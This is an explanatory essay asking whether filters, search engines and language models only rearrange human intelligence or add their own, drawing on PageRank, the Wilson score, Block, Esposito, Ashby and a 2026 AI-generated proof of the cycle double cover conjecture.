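# Computer-assisted human intelligence: do tools rearrange human thought or add their own?

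## What it means to say a tool only rearranges human intelligence

In computer-assisted human intelligence, people do the thinking and a computer selects, orders or displays the results. Search engines, recommendation lists, discussion forums and programs that draw arguments as diagrams all work roughly this way. The phrase is a description, not the name of a theory. When the output of such a tool looks clever, people dispute whether all of the cleverness came from those whose writing and judgements went in, or whether the tool supplied some of it. The same dispute now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their training starts from text that people wrote.

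### A sorted page and a proved theorem

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions. By default it puts the answer with the highest score on top, and the score is simply upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) compares this with a subtler rule that the discussion site Reddit had adopted for comments. Sorting by plain score favours whatever appeared early, since early comments have had the longest time to gather votes, as a reader explained under *New "Best" comment sorting system*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Reddit's rule looks at the share of votes that are upvotes and asks how low the true share could plausibly be, given how few people have voted. For a comment with *n* votes, of which a share *p* are upvotes, the ranking score is

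$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* sets the degree of confidence (about 1.645 for 95 per cent). Edwin B. Wilson derived the formula in 1927. A comment with ten upvotes and one downvote scores about 0.68. A comment with forty upvotes and twenty downvotes scores about 0.56 and goes below it, even though its plain score is 20 against 9. A comment with a single upvote gets 0.27 and waits near the bottom for more votes. Nothing in the formula refers to what any comment says. People wrote the comments and people judged them, and the program did arithmetic on the judgements.

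The other case is from July 2026, when OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about fifty years old. A graph here is a set of dots joined by lines called edges, and a cycle is a loop of edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture says that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an automated translation of the argument into 5,713 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The translation assumes only three classical theorems from the literature.

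This proof also builds on human work. It starts from a theorem that Kilpatrick and Jaeger established independently in the 1970s. In any graph without a bridge, one can label each edge with a string of three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels meeting at each dot add up to zero (two 1s in the same position cancel). The model contributed a way to replace each edge's single label with a pair of labels, so that any given label appears at a dot either twice or not at all. It needed to do this only for graphs in which three edges meet at every dot, since earlier work had shown that these suffice. The edges carrying a given label therefore form separate cycles, and because every edge carries two labels, every edge lies on exactly two cycles. A short linear algebra argument shows that suitable pairs always exist. The mathematician Jim Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double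 Cover Theorem*, likewise credits Jaeger with the single labels and OpenAI's model with the construction that turns them into pairs.

Some mathematicians would give the model less credit than that. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, traced the proof's core ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not cite. Bloom thought people could have found the proof in the 1980s. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, likewise reports that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried. Still, people had those methods for decades and did not combine them in this way. The case is also no longer isolated, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a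 broad range of further results from an internal model in October 2026.

In both cases human material went in and something useful came out, and one can ask how much of the usefulness was already in the material. A *contributor* is a person whose text, link, vote or rating a tool takes as input. Many contributors don't know they are contributing. MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* explains that Google's PageRank formula treats each link to a site as a vote for its quality. Amazon's recommendations draw on patterns in what customers buy. Even searching is a contribution, because the search engine records which results people choose to read, as Johnson (2007) says of Google in *King Algorithm*.

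A *filter* is a tool that chooses or ranks existing items without writing new ones, such as a sorted comment page. A *view renderer* shows existing material in another form, such as a map, a graph or a table. *Borrowed intelligence* is competence in a tool's output that comes from the people whose work or judgements it uses. *Added intelligence* is competence that comes from the tool's own processing rather than from any contributor. Saying that a tool only rearranges human intelligence means that all the competence in its output is borrowed.

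Wilson does not fit neatly into these definitions. He never voted on a Reddit comment, so he is not a contributor, yet his formula is a human achievement and it visibly improves the page. Whether to credit that improvement to the program or to Wilson depends on the distinction between having a competence and being its source.

### Van Gelder's three kinds of system

Tim van Gelder proposed a classification in a blog post in December 2006. He had trained in analytic philosophy and was working on Rationale, a program for diagramming arguments. A Boston Globe article had used the phrase "intelligence augmentation" for systems such as the Google Image Labeler, an online game that paired strangers and gave them points for typing keywords that described the same pictures. Players labelled as many pictures as they could in 90 seconds, and Google kept the keywords for its image search. The players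 could easily recognise a puppy in a photograph, which was close to impossible for a computer at that time.

Van Gelder thought the article had the phrase backwards. Intelligence augmentation already had a meaning, from the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, in which the person becomes smarter. Intelligence amplification, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote about in the 1950s, is closely related and means using machines to make people more capable at intellectual work. The device itself may have no intelligence at all, just as a shovel makes a person a far better digger but cannot dig on its own. With the Image Labeler, Google's search improved, but the players became no smarter.

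Van Gelder distinguished three approaches. Artificial intelligence makes computers smart on their own, with no human "in the box". Intelligence augmentation uses external systems, especially computers, to make people smarter. *Intelligence exploitation*, a term van Gelder coined for systems like the Image Labeler, makes a computer system smart by extracting human intelligence and redeploying it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn pennies for small tasks such as identifying objects in video frames, fits this last description almost literally. Johnson notes that Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a person hidden inside.

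The classification fits its own examples better than the two cases above. The comment page uses voters as part of the system, which makes it exploitation. But a programmer who finds the right answer in ten seconds instead of ten minutes has become more capable, which is augmentation. This is a minor problem, since van Gelder expected Rationale, an augmentation tool, to involve some of the other two categories as well. The labels are better read as functions a system can have than as exclusive types.

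The theorem is harder to classify. No person was feeding proof steps to GPT-5.6 while it ran, which points to artificial intelligence in van Gelder's sense. Yet "extracting and redeploying human intelligence" is a reasonable description of training a model on human writing. Van Gelder's post does not settle whether a person who wrote a graph theory paper in 1983 counts as a human in the box in 2026, and much of the disagreement about language models is over this question.

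### Origin, possession and control

The question "whose intelligence is it?" is difficult partly because it can mean three things: where a competence came from, who or what has it now, or who controls its use. The answers can differ for a single system.

A thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) shows most clearly the difference between where intelligence comes from and who has it. In it, a very large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing, a number that is astronomically large but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types out its next line. After the person replies, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine gives sensible replies for the full hour,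 but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster"; the programmers thought of everything it says, including any good puns.

Block denies that the same is true of every machine, even though people build them all. If designers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it then shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is still that person's even if it is largely the product of skilful parents. The conversation machine lacks intelligence of its own, in his view, because each of its replies repeats one that somebody had already worked out. Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, and so plays brilliant games without needing any skill at chess.

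By this standard, a competence that came from humans is not necessarily still only human. The standard also helps classify Wilson's case. The program ranks comments that Wilson could not have foreseen, so its rankings do not repeat any that Wilson made. But if the program has a competence of its own, it is a very small one, and Block would require much richer processing before calling anything intelligent.

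Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, classify systems by origin. They call AI "self-sufficient" only if it needs no human help during either development or operation, and they found no such system. They call everything else with some machine intelligence hybrid, including a program that no longer needs anyone, because human work went into making it. This is a sensible way to draw the line for their purpose, which is to get designers to take people into account at every stage. But a mathematician who once had teachers would fail a similar test. The fact that all present AI is hybrid reflects its history and doesn't show what it can now do unaided.

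It is also possible that neither the people nor the tool has the competence alone. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1* (Rodriguez and Pepe, 2009) treats the computer as one component of a larger intelligent system and compares it with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A hippocampus on its own is not intelligent, but a person without a working one is badly impaired. The paper describes web search in the same way. People express the value of pages by linking to them, and the computer calculates a ranking from billions of these links, which no person could do. This seems right as a description of search, but it leaves open how much each component supplies.

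A program can control the process even when people supply the answers. Prakash and Mathewson describe Bolt, a system that predicts which situations it is about to face and asks paid workers in advance what to do in each, so that a human answer is ready within milliseconds. The program selects the questions workers see and sets their order.

With the theorem it was nearly the other way round, because people controlled the task and the model found the construction. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* shows how much people decided beforehand. They set the problem and told the model to assume that a proof existed. They allowed it up to 64 agents (copies working in parallel), some of which had to attack every candidate proof, and told it to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. They also listed broad approaches to try, including the flow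 formulations from which the proof came. Within those limits the agents chose how to proceed, and according to The Decoder they finished in just under an hour.

### A working sense of intelligence

Legg and Hutter, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, informally define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends this kind of definition because it ties intelligence to performance that can be measured from outside, however the system achieves it. Under such a definition, the dispute over borrowed intelligence doesn't depend on a theory of the mind or on whether a system is conscious.

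One drawback of the definition is that Block's conversation machine would do very well on any conversation test lasting under an hour, even though Block devised it to show that performance is not enough. The two views can be combined because they answer different questions. Performance measures how much competence there is, but finding out whose it is requires looking at how the system produced its output and what went into it. Legg and Hutter's definition also takes breadth into account, and the comment page succeeds at only one kind of problem, so by that definition it has little intelligence to assign to anyone.

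### Language models and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, across an enormous collection of text, it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) states this objective formally as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. At this stage, the model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which correctly continued a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then went on to gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's preferences between responses, which teaches it to answer a question and stop.

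In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. For language models, the score often comes from a second model that imitates human ratings. It can also come from a checker, a program that compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. With a checker, people may supply the question and the answer, but nobody has to supply the reasoning that connects them. A model trained this way can therefore arrive at a method that no contributor wrote down, although it has usually been trained on a great deal of human writing first.

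Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, care how much of a system's competence is human and how much is added, because a system with human competence might also have human limits and values. If much of its competence is added, there is less reason to expect either.

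## The argument that a filter's intelligence is all borrowed

The claim that a filter has no intelligence of its own is easier to assess when its steps are written out.

1. People made every item that the tool shows.
2. The tool's rule does not judge what the items say. It only counts or sorts judgements that people have already made.
3. Competence that traces back to people belongs to those people.

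If all three premises hold, everything clever in the output is borrowed and the tool has no intelligence of its own. Premises 1 and 2 describe how a tool works, so anyone with access to the tool can check them. Premise 3 is a principle about ownership, and the argument depends on it because without it, someone could agree that every input is human and still think the tool does something clever with the inputs.

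People who build filters have described their work in much the same way. In *Ranking*, a set of slides for Google staff, Eric Lehman (2023) wrote: "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* dates the talk to the last quarter of 2016, and the slides became public as evidence in the antitrust case against Google. Lehman explained that people asked Google for relevant documents a billion times a day. Beyond some basic checks, Google hardly looked at the documents and mostly recorded how people reacted to them. If searchers responded well to a page, Google treated it as good, and the next searcher benefited. Another Google presentation in the case calls this two-way exchange with users the source of the search engine's "magic".

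### PageRank

PageRank, the formula Google started with, is the strongest case for the argument because it uses nothing from the text of a page. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, presented it as a remedy for the junk that keyword matching tended to return. They reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own page in the top ten results when someone searched for its name.

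PageRank gives every page a score that depends on the scores of the pages linking to it. Suppose the web has *N* pages, and pages *T*₁ to *Tₙ* link to page *A*. Write *L*(*T*) for the number of links going out of page *T*. Then

$$PR(A) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{L(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{L(T_n)}\right)$$

where *d* is a damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. (They printed the first term as 1 − *d*, but they also wanted the scores to add up to one, which requires dividing by *N*.) Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. Brin and Page offered a picture of what the score means. Imagine someone who clicks on links at random and, with a 15 per cent chance at each step, gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there.

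Take a web of three pages in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* = 0.85 the first term is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the three scores,

$$a = 0.05 + 0.85c, \qquad b = 0.05 + 0.425a, \qquad c = 0.05 + 0.425a + 0.85b$$

The 0.425 is half of 0.85, because A divides its vote between two pages. Substituting the second equation into the third gives *c* = 0.0925 + 0.78625*a*. Putting that into the first gives *a* ≈ 0.388, and then *b* ≈ 0.215 and *c* ≈ 0.397. For a large web, a computer starts with rough scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

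C ranks first, with two incoming links. A and B have one each, but A scores nearly twice as much as B because A's link comes from C, which links only to A, while B receives only half of A's vote. The calculation would be the same whatever the pages were about.

A *substitution test* replaces either the human inputs or the tool's rule with something random to see how much competence is lost. Suppose the names A, B and C are shuffled at random among the same arrows. The formula gives the same three scores, but 0.397 now goes to whichever page happens to land in the favoured position. The formula does no better on larger random networks. Rieder (2012), in *What is in PageRank*, ran it on a randomly generated network to study the damping factor. It produced a definite ranking, in which one of the eight highest-scoring points had only a single incoming link. But the points contained nothing to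 read and there was no reason to prefer one to another, so the ranking was of no use.

Randomising the links ruins PageRank's results, which is good evidence that PageRank depends on human judgement, but weaker evidence that this judgement supplies all of its competence. A detective given random clues would also fail, yet detectives contribute their own reasoning when the clues are real. Randomising the rule while keeping the real links ruins the results too, so randomising the links does not by itself show how much of the competence comes from the selection rule.

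PageRank was only one part of Google. The 1998 prototype also recorded which words appeared on each page, along with their position, type size and capitalization. It treated a link's text as a description of the page the link pointed to, because that text was often more accurate than the page's own. So the premise that the rule does not judge content is exactly true of PageRank but only roughly true of the search engine as a whole.

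### Esposito's version

The sociologist Elena Esposito gives a fuller version of the argument in *Artificial Communication* (2017). In her account, learning algorithms "parasitically" take advantage of what people do on the web. Google's founders gave up trying to make a program understand pages and used the choices of people who already understood them. The system's intelligence, she writes, is "still the intelligence of the users".

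Esposito argues that such algorithms reproduce communication rather than intelligence. She takes her idea of communication from another sociologist, Niklas Luhmann, who defined it by how the receiver interprets it. If a man waves away a fly and someone across the street takes it as a goodbye, communication has happened. Communication in this sense doesn't require shared thoughts, so a partner that has no thoughts might be able to take part.

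Over several decades, Luhmann built a card index with so many cross-references that a query could lead him to combinations he had never written down. He described using it as communicating with it. Esposito thinks search engines go further, because they rework what other people have done into an answer to the user's particular question, while a card index or a robotic toy that reacts to its owner mostly shows people their own ideas from another angle.

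The philosopher Paul D'Ambrosio (2023), in *Intelligent or Communicative*, a review of Esposito's later book, says that PageRank reflects the choices of previous users and in essence summarises widespread preferences. This is a little too simple, because a summary of preferences would have left A and B tied in the example above. Rieder also argues that people who call PageRank a popularity contest have misread it.

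Esposito concedes that algorithms also provide information that no human mind ever developed or could reconstruct, which is hard to reconcile with the three-premise argument. Google takes in what users supply and produces further information, which "cannot be attributed to anything except the algorithms". This is consistent with her view that information arises when a reader makes sense of something, since the algorithm can be the source of a surprising result while the reader does all the understanding. But if intelligence is a matter of performance, as in the working definition adopted earlier, then reliably producing useful information that no contributor had is a competence that did not come from any contributor. Esposito's case is therefore better support for the claim that the machine understands nothing than for the claim that all its competence is borrowed.

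Her reading of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, has the same tension. AlphaGo first learned from amateurs' online games, which gave it fairly coarse skills. It then played millions of games against itself and became far better than the amateurs. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its move 37 in one game astonished observers, who said no human would have thought of it. Go players later found the move beautiful and used it to rethink their strategy. Lee won only the fourth game, in which he played an improbable move of his own, number 78.

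Esposito sees this as a loop between people and machine. AlphaGo produced a move that no person would have made, people learned from it, and a person then found a reply that the program could not handle. She concludes that no algorithm can generate possibilities not implicit in the data it receives, and that AlphaGo learned nothing about the world and only became better at working.

The word "implicit" makes this conclusion hard to assess. The rules of Go already imply every legal game, including the one in which Lee played move 78, so in that sense he didn't generate a new possibility either. If "implicit" means something stronger, such as recognisable in the amateurs' games, move 37 looks like a counterexample. "Parasitic" also fits PageRank much better than AlphaGo, because most of the games that made AlphaGo strong were ones it played against itself. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*,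 Esposito later extended the account to ChatGPT, finding human input in its training data, tuning and feedback.

### Did people make everything on the page?

Premise 1, that people made every item shown, was already not quite true when Esposito wrote in 2017. By her figures, bots did at least 40 per cent of the editing on Wikipedia, and Amazon listed more than 100,000 titles by a business professor who had patented a method for producing books automatically. A defender can answer this without weakening the argument much, either by replying that people wrote the bots or by limiting the argument to collections that people wrote.

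A more serious difficulty is that a ranked list contains an order as well as items. In the three-page web, A's author chose to link to B and C, and C's author chose to link to A, but nobody compared A with B. The output still puts A well ahead of B, a claim that appears on none of the pages and may never have occurred to any of their authors.

Rieder's history includes an earlier example. From the 1930s, social psychologists asked the members of a school or factory whom they liked or admired most, and later researchers put the answers into a table with a row and a column for each person. In 1949 Leon Festinger pointed out that multiplying such a table by itself gives the number of two-step connections between any two people. If the question was about influence, the new table shows who influences many others through an intermediary. Each person had reported only their own choices, so the two-step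 pattern could easily be new to all of them. Rieder warns against dismissing calculations like this as tautologies.

The defender answers that the links already determined the order, just as pupils' heights determine the average height of their class, so working it out makes it visible but adds nothing. This has some merit, since anyone with the links, the formula and enough patience would get the same ranking. But the same standard would deny credit for mathematical proofs. The axioms of mathematics already implied the cycle double cover conjecture during the roughly fifty years before OpenAI's model proved it in July 2026, and whoever finds such a proof deserves credit. A better defence is that PageRank's calculation is routine arithmetic and takes no skill. That seems right, but it makes the difference between a ranking and a discovery one of degree.

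The comparison with average height also leaves out the choice of formula. The links determine the order only once somebody has chosen one.

### Does the rule only count?

Premise 2, that the rule just counts or sorts judgements people have made, looks like an understatement in light of PageRank's history. In 1953 the statistician Leo Katz, who wanted to measure people's standing in a group, complained that adding up votes was a popularity contest and would not find the real leaders. His index gave more weight to choices made by people whom many others chose, and it reduced the weight of indirect connections. In 1976 Pinski and Narin applied a similar idea to scientific journals and divided each journal's influence by the number of references it gave out. Rieder observes that adding a damping factor to their method essentially yields PageRank.

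The damping factor is a substantive choice. With a low value, a page's score depends mainly on its direct links, so it can rise by collecting many links from anywhere. With a high value, links from a few well-connected pages count for much more. Lowering *d* from 0.85 to 0.5 in the three-page web gives 0.359, 0.256 and 0.385, which keeps the same order but brings B closer to the other two. In Rieder's random network, the order changed. As the value fell in steps of 0.15, the point with a single incoming link slipped down the ranking and one with six links rose to the top. Nothing in the links shows which value is right. Rieder describes the setting as a commitment to a theory of how authority works, and because a person sets the value by hand, that theory also comes from a person.

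Other designers made different choices with the same data. HITS, which Jon Kleinberg published at nearly the same time, gives each page two scores, one for being an authority and one for pointing to good authorities. It calculates them only among pages that match the search, so a site can rank highly on one subject and poorly on another. PageRank gives each page a single score that applies to all subjects. HITS is arguably more sensible, but it needs far more computing because it has to calculate the scores for each search.

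So the rule contains competence that did not come from the people who made the links. That does not by itself make the rule intelligent, as two examples from the researcher Katja Grace help to show. To make toast, someone once had to hold bread near a fire, watch it and judge when it was done. A toaster holds the bread at a suitable distance from a predictable source of heat for a suitable time, without watching or judging. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of what rabbits look like and how to move a knife. With a mould, all the knowledge of rabbits is in the mould's shape, and nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence.

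PageRank resembles the mould. Katz, Pinski, Narin, Brin and Page worked out what makes one endorsement count for more than another, and the formula applies their answer to millions of pages that none of them ever saw. The defender can therefore repair premise 2 by adding the designers to the people whose judgement the tool uses. This keeps the conclusion that the competence is human but gives up the original claim about Google's users, which was that the competence belongs only to the contributors. Some of it belongs to designers who never linked to any of the pages, just as Edwin Wilson never voted on a Reddit comment.

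The repair also rests on an old idea about machines. In 1843, in *Notes by the Translator*, Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything"; it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every machine, whoever gave the order gets the credit for whatever a rule achieves.

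Lovelace added a qualification, which Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces with the better-known remark. She said people would see many subjects in "new lights" as they arranged mathematical truths for the Engine to work on. She expected mathematicians to learn from preparing the material, and did not credit the Engine itself with any of the insight.

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several replies to Lovelace, of uneven quality. The most famous is that machines often surprised him. *What got lost in translation* calls this a peculiar translation of Lovelace's point, since she wrote about originating, not surprising. The criticism is fair, because dice often surprise people without originating anything.

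Turing's stronger argument concerns why people expect no surprises from machines. He thought they assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, and so see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". His argument applies to the defence that PageRank's order was in the links all along, because nobody who looked at 26 million pages and their links could see the ranking. Turing also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

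Turing returned to Lovelace at the end of the paper, when discussing machines that learn. Turing compared an idea put into a mind with a neutron entering a pile of nuclear fuel. The neutron causes a small disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but keeps growing if the pile is above it. Turing suggested that most human minds are below critical size and on average give back less than one idea for each one they receive, but that a few turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing wanted to explore whether a machine could be made to do the same. A machine that learned seemed the most likely way, because its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

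A defender of the argument can correctly say that PageRank is plainly below critical size, since the same links always produce the same scores and nothing grows from them. The claim is much less clear for the systems that Google added later. In testimony to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), Lehman described programs that looked for patterns in what people clicked on. If people had behaved a certain way in 300 similar cases, such a program would predict the same behavior in the 301st. As Google moved to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), the patterns became more complex. No engineer wrote those patterns down, so it is hard to maintain that the programs did only what somebody knew how to order. The defender can still point out that every pattern came from human clicks, but the argument then depends on the premise about ownership.

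### Does competence belong to whoever it came from?

Premise 3 proves too much as it stands. A surgeon learned her skill from teachers, who learned theirs from their own teachers. If competence belongs to its source, the surgeon has none, and neither does anyone before her, however far back we trace it. This objection adapts Turing's remark about the planted seed. It also fits the distinction between where a competence came from and who has it now, which Block's conversation machine, with its stored list of replies, illustrated earlier.

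The defender could restrict the premise to tools, but that would assume the point in dispute. To answer the objection, the defender has to identify something the surgeon does with what she was taught that a filter does not do with what it receives.

One plausible candidate is the difference between learning something and passing it on. Block compares the conversation machine with a two-way radio. When an intelligent person speaks through a radio, it gives sensible replies to whatever one says, but the capacity for sensible replies belongs to the person. The conversation machine has a capacity that the radio lacks, since it can reply even though its programmers did their thinking beforehand and never hear the question. Block nevertheless counts both as conduits for other people's intelligence. Someone who has memorised replies in Chinese without understanding the language is in the same position.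 According to Block, the more a performance echoes someone else's intelligence, the more misleading it is as evidence of the system's own.

The people who make links are like Block's programmers, since they do their part before anyone types a search. PageRank does more than repeat their judgments, because no linker composed the ranking. Still, its limits show how little of their work it has taken over. A page with no incoming links gets the minimum score, 0.15 divided by the number of pages, whether it contains a cure for malaria or nothing at all. It keeps that score until people link to it. A surgeon, by contrast, can examine a patient her teachers never met. Lehman's slides describe the same weakness in the part of Google that relied on people's reactions. When a document was new, recently changed or rarely shown, the fakery failed and "we look stupid".

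Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of failure matters. Block holds that a machine that never failed could still lack intelligence because of how it produced its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the conversation machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The two approaches agree about filters. The formula uses nothing from the page's content, so the tool cannot tell a good new page from a bad one.

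So the defender has a good answer about PageRank, but it relies on a weaker premise, that competence a tool merely passes on belongs to the people it came from. Under that premise, the defender has to show for each tool not only that all its inputs are human, but also that it merely passes them on. This is mostly true of PageRank, apart from what its designers contributed, but it is already doubtful for a program that extends people's judgments of 300 cases to a 301st that nobody has judged.

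Lehman seems to have expected the doubt to grow. The slides in which Lehman admits to faking it also describe learning from users as the key to machines that truly understand language. Under the original version of premise 3, machines could never come to understand language this way, however well they performed, because whatever they learned from users would still belong to the users.

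## Whether choosing among human work is itself intelligent

A filter only chooses among things people have made, so any competence of its own must lie in its choices. W. Ross Ashby thought that intelligence might consist entirely of choosing well. People who think a filter's intelligence is all borrowed tend to treat choosing as a small service to those who did the real work.

### Ashby on selection

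At the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby remarked that in almost every puzzle the solver must pick one thing from a set, such as the right number of apples in John's sack out of all possible numbers, or the right line out of all the lines one could draw through a pattern of dots. A child who names an object in an intelligence test likewise picks one word out of many. Ashby suggested that intellectual power may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". If a talking machine kept answering difficult problems correctly, he thought, we could hardly deny that it was showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

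Selection in this sense means cutting down a set of possibilities, and Ashby measured it in bits. Halving the possibilities takes one bit, so picking one item out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. Picking one item from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 bits, which is equivalent to answering twenty yes-or-no questions. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits. If one person makes a 2-bit selection from the pack and another adds a 3-bit selection, their combined 5 bits are too few to settle on a single card, whatever method they used.

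Bits measure how far a selection narrows the possibilities, not how hard it was to make. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, a choice of about one in 10⁷³. Testing a million atoms a second would take around 10⁶⁷ seconds. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining universe contains the atom would take about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second. Both methods make the same selection, but the fast one needs somebody who can answer each question, and the number of bits doesn't measure what it takes to know the answers.

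The number also depends on the set of possibilities one starts from. An exercise in Ashby's book asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen chooses it from three submitted designs, the answer is 1.58 bits. Both answers are right because they measure different choices. The artists had ruled out almost every arrangement of dots that nobody would want on a stamp before the Queen chose. Similarly, a filter that works on finished human writing usually selects from possibilities that people have already narrowed down.

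Ashby also thought that machines could amplify selection. He compared this with a crane, whose operator makes small movements that control a large amount of power from coal. The crane doesn't really multiply the operator's strength, as its designer knows, but someone with a ship to unload can sensibly act as if it does. His example for selection was a water bath that needs warming or cooling 100 times a day. Correcting it by hand for a year takes 36,500 one-bit choices. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer gets about 36 times as much selection out over the year as went in.

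In a similar example with air conditioners, Ashby traced the extra selection partly to the people who designed and made the machines and partly to the environment, which supplies the temperature at each moment. So even a simple device can make correct choices using information that no person gave it. Ashby thought genes amplify selection too, by building a brain that learns from its surroundings and becomes more capable than any brain the genes could have specified in detail.

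Ashby also wrote "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists in a 1956 collection edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff describes a typical amplifier as having one part that generates possible courses of action and another that selects among them by a criterion set from outside. The two parts exchange information until something meets the criterion. If a programmer lists every good move for a chess computer, the computer can be no better than the programmer. But it can overtake the programmer if it works out more alternatives and remembers more of what succeeded and failed. According to Krippendorff, the intelligence enters through the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine. People therefore get credit for setting up the process, but they need not already have had the competence the machine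 reaches. Someone can define checkmate, for example, without being able to beat a strong player.

One objection to Ashby is that choosing requires a set to choose from. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and then to choose among what has been distinguished, and says that Ashby dealt mainly with choosing. This criticism is fair, and it matters for filters because the people who wrote the comments on a comment page came up with all the alternatives.

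Good thinkers also probably spend little time comparing finished candidates. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a discussion on LessWrong, participants noted that human problem-solvers may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and that most of their effort goes into subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a routine method for solving simultaneous equations, gives the answer without evaluating any candidates. Ashby could reply that these methods still reduce many possibilities to one, so his measure covers them. But then "selection" includes working an answer out from scratch, which a filter never does. Even if all intelligence is selection in Ashby's broad sense, picking from a list is not necessarily intelligent.

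### From expert answers to Borges's library

How much a filter contributes depends heavily on what it has to choose from. Suppose eight experts have each answered a medical question and a filter picks the best answer, which is a 3-bit choice. If it picked at random instead, the reader would still get an expert's answer, so the experts deserve most of the credit.

At the other extreme is the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941). It contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books. Picking out a particular one takes about 6.1 million bits, exactly as many as writing it one character at a time. If a filter could find the true books, the result would be entirely the filter's doing, because the shelves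 hold every true book along with countless false versions. The filter would still only be choosing among existing items, so the fact that a tool only chooses doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the quality of people's drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a filter always picks the best of *n* drafts. Measured in standard deviations above the average draft, the expected quality of the winner is

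$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draft scores below *x*. The formula accounts for the possibility that any one of the *n* drafts has quality *x* and the other *n* − 1 are worse. The result is about 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On a scale where the average draft scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15, the winners would score about 123, 138 and 149.

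A filter can select a result far better than its contributors usually produce, but the returns diminish. Each tenfold increase in drafts requires another 3.3 bits of selection, yet going from 10 drafts to 100 improves the winning draft by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by only 0.73. Improving ten people's drafts by one standard deviation would help about as much as collecting a hundred drafts instead of ten.

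These figures assume that the filter recognises quality perfectly. Suppose instead that its scores correlate with true quality at *r*, and that scores and quality are jointly normal. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, the winner is on average better than a typical draft by

$$r\,\sigma\,E_n$$

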